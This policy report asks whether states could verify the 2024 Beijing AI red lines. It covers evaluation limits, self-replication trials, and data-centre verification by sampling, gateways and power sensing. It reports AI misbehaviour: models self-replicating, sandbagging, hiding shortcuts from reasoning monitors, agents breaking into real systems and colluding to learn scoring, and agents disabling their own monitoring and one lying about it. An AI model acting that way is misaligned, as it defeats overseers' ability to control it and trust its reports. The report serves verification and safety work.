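# Can states verify the Beijing red lines on AI? The objection and the replies

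## What the Beijing statement asks for and why critics say it cannot be checked

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed five limits that no artificial intelligence (AI) system should cross, whoever builds or runs it. They called the limits red lines and meant them to help rival countries coordinate. A state that keeps to such an agreement needs some way to find out whether the others are keeping to it too, an old problem in arms control known as verification. Critics of international limits on AI hold that nobody could verify them, and that states will therefore ignore them.

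The scientists met as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group first met in Oxford and has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the London meeting in 2026, participants turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

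The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. Twenty-four people signed the resulting statement, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Besides Bengio and Yao, they included Geoffrey Hinton, like them a winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua. The signatories from Chinese AI companies included Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and Tian Tian of RealAI. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Nobody took on an obligation, and Concordia AI pointed out that Zhipu AI and ByteDance did not commit to any concrete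 safety measure.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out its red lines in just over a hundred words. The signatories said the list was not exhaustive.

| Red line | What the signatories want to rule out | Ability or act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as making an exact copy. | Ability |
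| Power seeking | A system taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Act |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially improves anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention | An effect on its users; the treaty violation is an act |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability |
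| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators, consistently, about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines | Ability |

The last column affects how an inspector would check each line. A system breaks the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception simply by being able to do the thing, even if it never does. Checking these lines requires an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A system breaks the line on power seeking only by acting, so an inspector would need a record of what it did. The weapons line has two parts. Testing the first would mean comparing what people accomplish with and without the system. The second invokes two treaties, which bind states rather than AI systems.

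A ban on an ability is the more cautious choice because it applies to a dangerous system before anyone uses it. Such a ban also depends heavily on evaluations, which the deception line is partly meant to protect. If a model can reliably fool its testers, their results on the other four lines are of little use.

### The roadmap, and what it leaves out

The signatories added a plan for enforcement. They called on each government to immediately set up a domestic register of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the processing power used to train or run a model), but named no figures. The register should let a government see the most advanced AI within its borders and give it ways to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. National regulators should then adopt matching requirements, and an international audit should decide whether each country's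 rules meet the global standard. Countries that fail would lose access to global markets.

Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of suitable evidence. The signatories also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

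Under this scheme, a developer reports to its own government, which writes rules, and international auditors compare those rules with a standard. No one from one state inspects a system or data centre in another, so a country with excellent laws could pass the audit while running a secret military laboratory. The penalty, loss of market access, hurts a company that wants to sell abroad but not a ministry that trains a model for its own use. The signatories called for multilateral agreements with "enforcement mechanisms to ensure red lines are not crossed", but they did not describe the mechanisms.

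### The objection as an argument

Critics fill this gap with a short argument:

1. Holding back pays for a state only if its rivals hold back too.
2. A state can count on its rivals' restraint only if it can verify it.
3. No state can verify another state's restraint in AI.
4. So no state will hold back, whatever it has signed.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the first premise is doubtful for some of the Beijing lines. A government has its own reasons to avoid a system that copies itself without permission or deceives its designers, whatever its rivals do. The premise is more plausible where restraint means giving up something a rival could use, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks or the months spent on careful testing.

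The second premise has support in China as well as in the West. Dong Ting, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua, in effect accepts it. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that, from Washington's point of view, a safety pledge without external verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Beijing, for its part, worries that evaluations designed around American companies' closed models serve those companies.

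The objection therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which combines three claims. One is that AI work has no outward signature, so an outsider cannot see it happening. Another is that a red line is a negative ("no system can do this"), which no finite search can prove. The last is that an inspection thorough enough to settle the matter would expose the inspected state's secrets. Evidence against one of these claims does not refute the other two.

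This argument concerns international limits on AI in general. The journalist Eugene van der Watt raised a different doubt about the Beijing text. In DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), he wondered whether some of the lines had already been crossed, or soon would be, and whether people could tell if a model was hiding its intention to cross one. His worry is about people checking AI models, which is a separate issue from whether one government can check another.

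### Koonin on the missing signature

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes the fullest recent case for the claim about signatures in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He accepts that governments can regulate AI use domestically, but argues against attempts to limit the development of more capable systems worldwide.

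Koonin ranks three technologies by how easily an outsider can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest. Making them takes uranium or plutonium, as well as enrichment plants, reactors and tests that satellites, seismic stations and air samples can pick up. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit the facilities and count the material, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded them for periods. Biological weapons are in the middle. A sophisticated laboratory may be enough to make them, but firms that synthesise DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, large trials need animal or human subjects, and a state that vaccinates its population before an attack leaves traces.

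AI comes last, with nothing comparable to detect. The chips are sold openly and the methods are published. A model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, take seconds to copy. A data centre for advertising or weather modelling differs from one that trains a language model "only in degree, not in kind". Koonin's most specific example is training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cloud cluster, a job he calls "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload".

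He gives no measurements to support this claim, though measurements could settle it. The claim is also ambiguous about where the observer is. The two data centres may well look alike from orbit, but an inspector inside the building, with access to the chips, the cables or the operator's records, would have much more evidence. The IAEA also inspects sites in person. The owner of a rented cluster also knows the customer and sends the bills.

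Koonin's argument also mixes different scales. He says his subject is the "large-scale training that produces the next generation of foundation models", but his examples include a credit card, a cloud account and a laboratory in a bedroom. A hidden project that small threatens the red lines only if it can cross one. He does establish the narrower point that the remote sensing that helped with nuclear weapons will not be enough by itself for AI.

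Koonin also argues that states comply with agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect when it doesn't, and he takes the record of climate treaties as a warning. He sees a greater temptation to defect with AI because it brings military advantage as well as economic gain. In his view, open societies would comply in plain view, while compliance by authoritarian states would be "voluntary and unverifiable", so a treaty would bind the competitors of the states it was meant to restrain. He also doesn't expect voters to accept limits for long on a technology that promises better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. Not everyone at Hoover agrees. Koonin notes that a companion paper by the historian Niall Ferguson recommends a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

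Koonin still favours targeted agreements where "verification is more tractable". His candidates are weapons that kill without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical agents, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. The second is very close to the Beijing line on weapons. His template is the screening of DNA orders, but DNA companies do that screening, and he does not explain what an inspector would examine at the AI developer. His case is therefore mostly political, because it relies on the harm being grave, the legitimate uses being few, and governments possibly staying willing.

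### Negatives and secrets

The claim about negatives does not depend on Koonin's comparison. One clear case is enough to show that a state has broken a red line, but to show that the state has kept it, an inspector would have to rule out both a hidden ability in the system under test and a second system somewhere else.

Evaluations help with the first task but cannot complete it, because a model that fails to write a working attack for one team of testers may succeed for another team with better instructions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice six months after the Beijing statement, concedes that testing can warn of risks but yields only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". Dong adds that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluations are no use for the second task, looking for other systems.

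Koonin's own verdict on nuclear inspection suggests that verification doesn't require proof. He calls the inspection regime imperfect but "not nothing", and nobody ever proved to the IAEA that a country had no hidden centrifuges. The objection would be decisive if verification did require proof. An agreement can also replace the sweeping negative claim with narrower ones about particular models and sites. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum, calls these "concrete, checkable claims".

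Secrecy is a different problem, because more thorough inspections make it worse. A copy of a model's weights is a copy of the model. Koonin points out how quickly weights can be copied to show that models are hard to trace, but the same fact should worry a state that is about to admit foreign inspectors. They could leave with the product of an enormous investment, or with a detailed picture of a military system. Dong asks for independent checks that expose neither weights nor trade secrets, and believes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or the data. Dong does not show this working on a large model, and describes verifiable safety as a field still at an early stage.

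### The replies from Venice and Shanghai

The scientists of the dialogues met in Venice in September 2024 and focused on what was missing, a way to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Two of their three proposals mainly concern what happens inside each country. They call for national authorities to agree on registration, incident reports and contingency plans, and for developers of the most capable models to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

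The remaining proposal, which bears directly on the objection, was for research into techniques that would let states "rigorously verify" safety claims by developers "and potentially other states". Governments would begin by checking a developer's evaluation results, and whether the promised safeguards are in place, by methods that protect confidential information. In the future, the same methods "may" let one state check what another declares about its large training runs. Comprehensive verification would come eventually, through independent audits, software that records what happened, and mechanisms in AI chips. To pay for this, IDAIS wanted funds that grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. It also wanted international teams to both build and attack the methods, so that every side could trust the result.

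In effect, this grants the third premise as a description of 2024 but denies that it has to stay true. The signatories were optimistic because verification methods that all sides trusted had made agreements possible before, despite geopolitical tension. Koonin's comparison directly challenges that reasoning, since he thinks the earlier methods worked because of physical features that AI lacks.

Signatories at the next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to the organisers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. These lines concern actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes them as "behavioral" (Concordia's chief executive was among the signatories). Most of the Beijing lines forbade abilities instead. The change makes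 checking easier because an action can leave a record for an inspector to find, but it would also let a state own a system capable of a devastating cyberattack and remain in compliance until the system carried one out. The signatories also warned that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", which is a problem for any scheme that relies on testing.

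Dong thinks governments should build such machinery without waiting for trust. On Dong's account, Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspection because neither side trusted the other. The American and Chinese governments have so far been less ambitious. In September 2026 their negotiators agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system relies on self-reporting, and a government hiding a dangerous model would also have reason to hide its accidents.

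## Turning a red line into a claim that can be tested

The Beijing line on power seeking forbids an AI system to "unduly increase its power and influence". An inspector could not test that sentence because it covers every system in a country, gives no unit for power, and does not define how much of an increase is undue. The rule could therefore forbid an office assistant from giving itself access to one more folder, yet allow a trading program to make its bank very rich.

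Two states that want to check each other must first agree on a claim narrower than the red line. A checkable claim specifies a system, a test and a passing threshold, and comes with evidence that an outsider can examine. For power seeking, the claim might be that the agent with a given identifier held only the permissions on a given list last month, and that the site's access records show it obtained no others. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. An inspector with the records could check this claim, but it covers much less than the red line does, since an agent can stay within its permissions and still talk an official into a bad decision.

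Providing the evidence raises the problem of secrecy again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims, warns that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties list a few claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including the model's weights, customers' data and the test questions.

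The same exercise for all five lines leaves a remainder each time.

| Red line | What testers could measure | What stays a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | How often a given model copies itself to another machine in a fixed number of trials | Whether an instruction to copy counts as human approval, and how much help is too much |
| Power seeking | Permissions, accounts, money and compute that an agent obtained beyond those its task required | How much is "undue" |
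| Weapons | How much better people do at relevant tasks with the model than without it | How large a gain is "substantial", and which tasks can stand in for building a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Which practice networks the model breaks into without help | Whether success there means serious losses in a real network |
| Deception | How often a model hides something that the testers already know | Whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake, and whether a clean result means an honest model |

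Negotiators would have to settle the last column before any inspector set out.

### Weapons as a chain of four claims

Testers can measure how much a model helps with weapons work, usually called uplift, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with non-experts. Those with AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

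Such trials need volunteers and a laboratory, so testers also use sets of questions. Human experts scored 44% on a set about troubleshooting biology experiments, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Every frontier model that AISI tests now beats the experts. If the threshold were set at expert level, all of these models would exceed it, and the two states would have to bargain over a higher one.

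They would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has examined. Its experts needed ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. If the aim is to measure what a state could do with its own model, the safeguards should be off, because the state can remove them.

Suppose the two states agree on a test and a threshold. The inspected state could then make four claims:

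1. The developer has fingerprinted the model. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so it identifies the model without revealing it.
2. The model with that fingerprint scores below the agreed threshold on the agreed weapons tests.
3. The data centres that the state has declared run only fingerprinted and approved models.
4. The state has no large undeclared data centre.

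The first two claims concern the model and the last two concern computers. Each is of little use alone. Without the fingerprint, the inspected state could submit a weak model for testing and run a strong one. Without the claims about computers, inspectors would not know what else the state is running, or where, even if the model passed every test.

The chain still contains a negative, which critics say nobody can prove, but it changes "no system anywhere can do this" into one statement about a known list of machines and another about the absence of large buildings full of chips. Inspectors can at least search for such buildings. However well they searched, the fourth claim would not cover a dangerous model that needs only a small site.

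Shih and colleagues, a dozen Chinese and Western authors, discuss this kind of translation in their paper of 24 November 2026 for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the weapons example, oversight would mean people who watch the tests and read the records. Proof could be a cryptographic demonstration that the model on the site is the one that passed. Infrastructure could include monitoring devices in the data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) has a similar list and adds legal protection for whistleblowers, who can support or contradict their employer's claims. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will take more research and testing.

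The third claim also requires somebody to approve models before they run. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could monitor each other's data centres, includes a rule that states put each AI system on an approved list before deployment, "including internal-only deployment". A system might qualify by passing a standard set of evaluations that changes as tests improve. The rule would also cover a ministry that trains a model only for itself, a case the Beijing roadmap leaves out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider how states could verify that developers evaluate a model's risks before deploying it.

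Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch to be a state secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The weapons chain avoids this problem by approving only models that would be of little help for that purpose. But a model that is good at vaccine research may well fail the weapons test. States unwilling to give up such models would also need a list of permitted users, and inspectors would have to find out who used a model and for what, which takes much more evidence than finding out which model ran.

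A fingerprint identifies a model's weights, but the model's abilities also depend on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and prompts it to plan. UK AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving the scaffolding alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how some AI agents rewrote the files that held their own standing instructions during 48 hours on a social network for agents. When the researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models, the models became somewhat harder to trick, but a fingerprint of the weights would not have shown the change. Cankaya wants developers to lodge fingerprints of the scaffolding too, and of every version of the model that they save during training.

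Dong proposes that checks continue after a model is approved. Before release, third parties would run tests that others can repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong argues that this turns safety spending into "an investment with demonstrable value". Since developers update models quickly, verification "cannot be a one-off certificate". In the weapons chain, every update produces a new fingerprint, and the model must be tested again.

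Dong also expects the origin of the test data to stay contentious. For weapons, this is because a good set of questions reveals what its writers know about weapons, and because a developer who sees the questions in advance can train a model to fail them.

### Whether any model has crossed the replication line

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two AI models had already crossed the replication line. They counted a trial as a success if the system, without human help, created a separate working copy of itself that stayed running. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The researchers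 gave each model scaffolding that made it plan three steps ahead, told it to replicate itself and left it alone. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program it was running on.

The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves. Yet in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found, in the first edition of its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), that no model it tested had crossed a red line. The laboratory put several reasoning models in a "yellow zone" for replication, which calls for closer monitoring.

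UK AISI's RepliBench divides replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping it there. The tasks include getting past a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did better at the early stages than at the later ones, and UK AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

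Newer trials are harder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research in the United States, required models to break into another computer before copying anything to it. The target computers had no defences and contained easy flaws planted for the test. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. The Claude models were copying Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, one instruction set off a chain of copies across machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

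The latest results come from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether models could spread across cheap household devices. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole replication cycle on a simulated network, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, signed the Beijing statement. The simulated devices could be entered without a login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication.

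These groups largely agree about what happened in the trials but disagree about what counts as crossing the line. The Beijing text forbids replication without explicit human approval and help, and the Fudan researchers had told their models to replicate. On one reading, that instruction was the approval, so nothing crossed the line. On another, the line concerns ability, and a system that can copy itself when told to could also do so without being told. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a stricter standard under which a model must also earn money and use it to obtain more compute. The commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* points out that the Fudan systems did not meet this standard.

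Another disagreement is over whether to measure a model's ability to replicate itself or its tendency to try. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports that models with identical success at replication can pose very different risks, depending on when they try it. Refusals raise the same issue in the Palisade figures. The larger Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests and succeeded in nine of the remaining 47, which is 19% of the attempts it made but 7% of all requests. The higher figure is the right one for a ban on an ability, because an owner can train refusals away.

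An inspector can't take a threshold from the companies, either. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer holds up a release because of it. Two states could still write their own threshold, requiring that a specified model with specified scaffolding copy itself to a machine it has not been given in fewer than a set number of trials out of a hundred. The difficulty would be political, because models that anyone can already download would fail a strict version. None of these trials measures self-improvement, the other half of the red line.

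### What the 2026 break-ins add on cyberattacks

Testers can grade cyberattack tasks by the skill a human would need. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half, and one had finished a task that normally requires a human expert with ten years' experience. However, the Beijing line concerns attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and attacks on a practice network don't cause real losses.

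In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic's models also reached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

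The incidents show that AI agents can break into the systems of real organisations without a person directing each step. They do not establish that the agents could cause losses on the scale the red line covers, and the two states would still have to choose a graded task as a stand-in for such losses. The break-ins also show that the tests are dangerous, so a joint American and Chinese test site would have to contain the agents it tested.

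How the incidents came to light matters as much for verification. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published a list of cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

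This is discouraging for a state that would depend on a rival's incident reports. OpenAI is based in an allied country, and the portal belonged to the Australian government, yet the news took about three months to arrive.

Outsiders with access did better. METR could work out roughly how many agents took part and what their goals seemed to be. In its own controlled tests, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Dong cites this finding as a reason for building verification. An inspecting state would need comparable access, and the agreement would have to guarantee it.

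### Deception and the evidence for the other lines

Deception is the hardest line to check because it casts doubt on the tests for the other four. A low weapons score may mean only that the model deliberately underperformed, which testers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that even models several generations old can sandbag subtly when told to. Its detection methods included reading what a model writes and looking for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The second method worked well on small models, but both were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. By late 2025, AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. That is mildly reassuring, but detection methods that become less accurate as models grow provide little assurance about the largest ones.

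Many testers rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but training can easily ruin this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved far more than it had.

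Nobody at Google intended this, but a state that wanted its model to pass an inspection could do the same thing on purpose, and the finished model might show no trace of it. Small amounts of bad data could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.

An agreement could include claims about how the developer trained the model, such as that it never penalized the model's written reasoning. Cankaya proposes that states keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and that developers submit fingerprints of intermediate training data. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and check it for a penalty of the kind Google described. This turns part of the deception line into a claim about computing records, which a model can't change by underperforming on a test.

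The case is different when a model has access to the records. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even with full access to its own systems, OpenAI could not judge whether the agents were seeking power, deceiving their developer or just being overzealous. A foreign inspector could at least insist that the monitoring equipment stay out of the agents' reach.

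## Checking the computers a state has declared

In the weapons example, the inspected state claims that its declared data centres run only fingerprinted and approved models. An inspector who walked through one could count the chips but could not tell what they were computing. The inspecting state therefore needs a record of the site's workloads and a reason to trust the record.

Many proposals share a procedure for this:

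1. The operator, meaning the company or ministry that runs the site, keeps a full record of its workloads and hands over a fingerprint of each segment. The record itself stays with the operator.
2. Network taps, devices that record the data passing through a cable, produce fingerprints of the site's traffic.
3. The inspecting state picks segments at random.
4. The operator sends the data behind those segments to a secure cluster of computers. The cluster checks the data against the fingerprints and then runs the work again to see whether the result matches, a step known as recomputation.

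The operator has to commit to the record before anyone chooses the samples. If the inspecting state named its samples first, the operator could prepare an honest account of those segments and invent the rest. Once the operator has handed over the fingerprints, it can no longer alter a segment unnoticed, so it can hide something only if the draw misses it. The draw must also be unpredictable, because an operator that could guess the samples could prepare for them in advance.

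A commitment stops an operator from changing the record later, but the operator could still commit to a month of false records. The taps make this harder, since the record must also match the traffic that crossed the cables.

For a chatbot, a segment might contain a user's request, the fingerprint of the model, its settings and its answer. The cluster reruns the request on the same model and compares the answers. The two answers may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because chips round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. They can match exactly if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same, so the operator has to log these details too.

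### What a random sample can catch

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspecting state checks *k* segments. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. A 95% chance requires about 3/*f* checks, or 300 if 1% of the segments are false. This number hardly depends on the size of the site.

A rare violation is much harder to catch. If one segment in 100,000 is false, the same 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the inspecting state would have to check 95,000 segments.

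Sampling therefore works best against violations that use a lot of compute. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and would leave many false segments, whereas a single request for help with a pathogen might leave only one among millions.

The formula also assumes that recomputation never makes a mistake. If it detected only half of the false segments, the inspecting state would need about twice as many checks. If one honest segment in a thousand failed to match because of rounding, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The two states would need a rule for repeating a failed check before either accused the other.

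Sampling cannot reveal work the operator never recorded. If the operator left a tenth of its chips out of the record, every sampled segment could still pass. The inspecting state must therefore also add up the declared work and check whether the site had capacity for more.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Each state has reason to suspect taps that the other builds. The inspecting state worries that the operator's tap will leave out some of the data, and the operator worries that the inspector's tap will be used for spying. Building a chip that both sides trust is difficult because its manufacturer can hide flaws that are very hard to find.

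Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose getting around this by routing all traffic into and out of the site through a gateway containing some parts that the operator trusts and others that the inspecting state trusts. Simple optical splitters divide the light in the fibres, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The inspecting state receives only fingerprints of the traffic, and the operator can confirm from its own copy that nothing else left the building. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

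Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete design still needs practical testing. The design also works only if the site has no other way to communicate, so somebody would have to guard the building to ensure this.

The largest remaining leak is data hidden in the AI model's own answers. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact recomputation would reduce this. The gateway mainly stops the results of secret work from leaving, so the inspecting state would need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

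### Three research agendas and their timetables

In a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues combine network taps with five other layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Any one of the six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and a state that wanted to cheat would have to get past them all.

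They found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. The unfinished work includes suitable taps and sensors, software to analyse the readings, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and the trusted clusters needed for recomputation. They expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until this work has progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

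*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that a state can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The plan depends on special verification hardware in data centres and on a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run tests on secret data. For AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain "limited" even after the five years.

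*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras without waiting for chips that report their own location. They could also require the operator to wire its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry written answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data between groups that are training a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

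This makes verification possible sooner, but it means admitting foreign inspectors to sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they review need years of research, and they call the trusted computers required for recomputation "a tall order".

A later review supports their caution. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. For example, a meter inside the chip that counts its operations could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. All these researchers would agree with Koonin that a rigorous technical check is not available today, but unlike him, they treat this as an engineering problem that states could solve.

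### What the power supply reveals

An inspector can take power readings by clamping a sensor to a cable, without relying on the operator's chips or software. Scher and Thiergart expected workloads to be difficult to identify this way if a state was trying to hide them. Tests in 2026 gave better results than they had predicted, at least on single chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip about ten million times a second. Their recordings cover 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not seen before. One disguise reduced the detection rate to between 48 and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

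In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used software that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU, including runs that disguised training in five ways. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

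It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would send inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Even a correct alarm would show only that the chip had run something undeclared, which might be an honest mistake.

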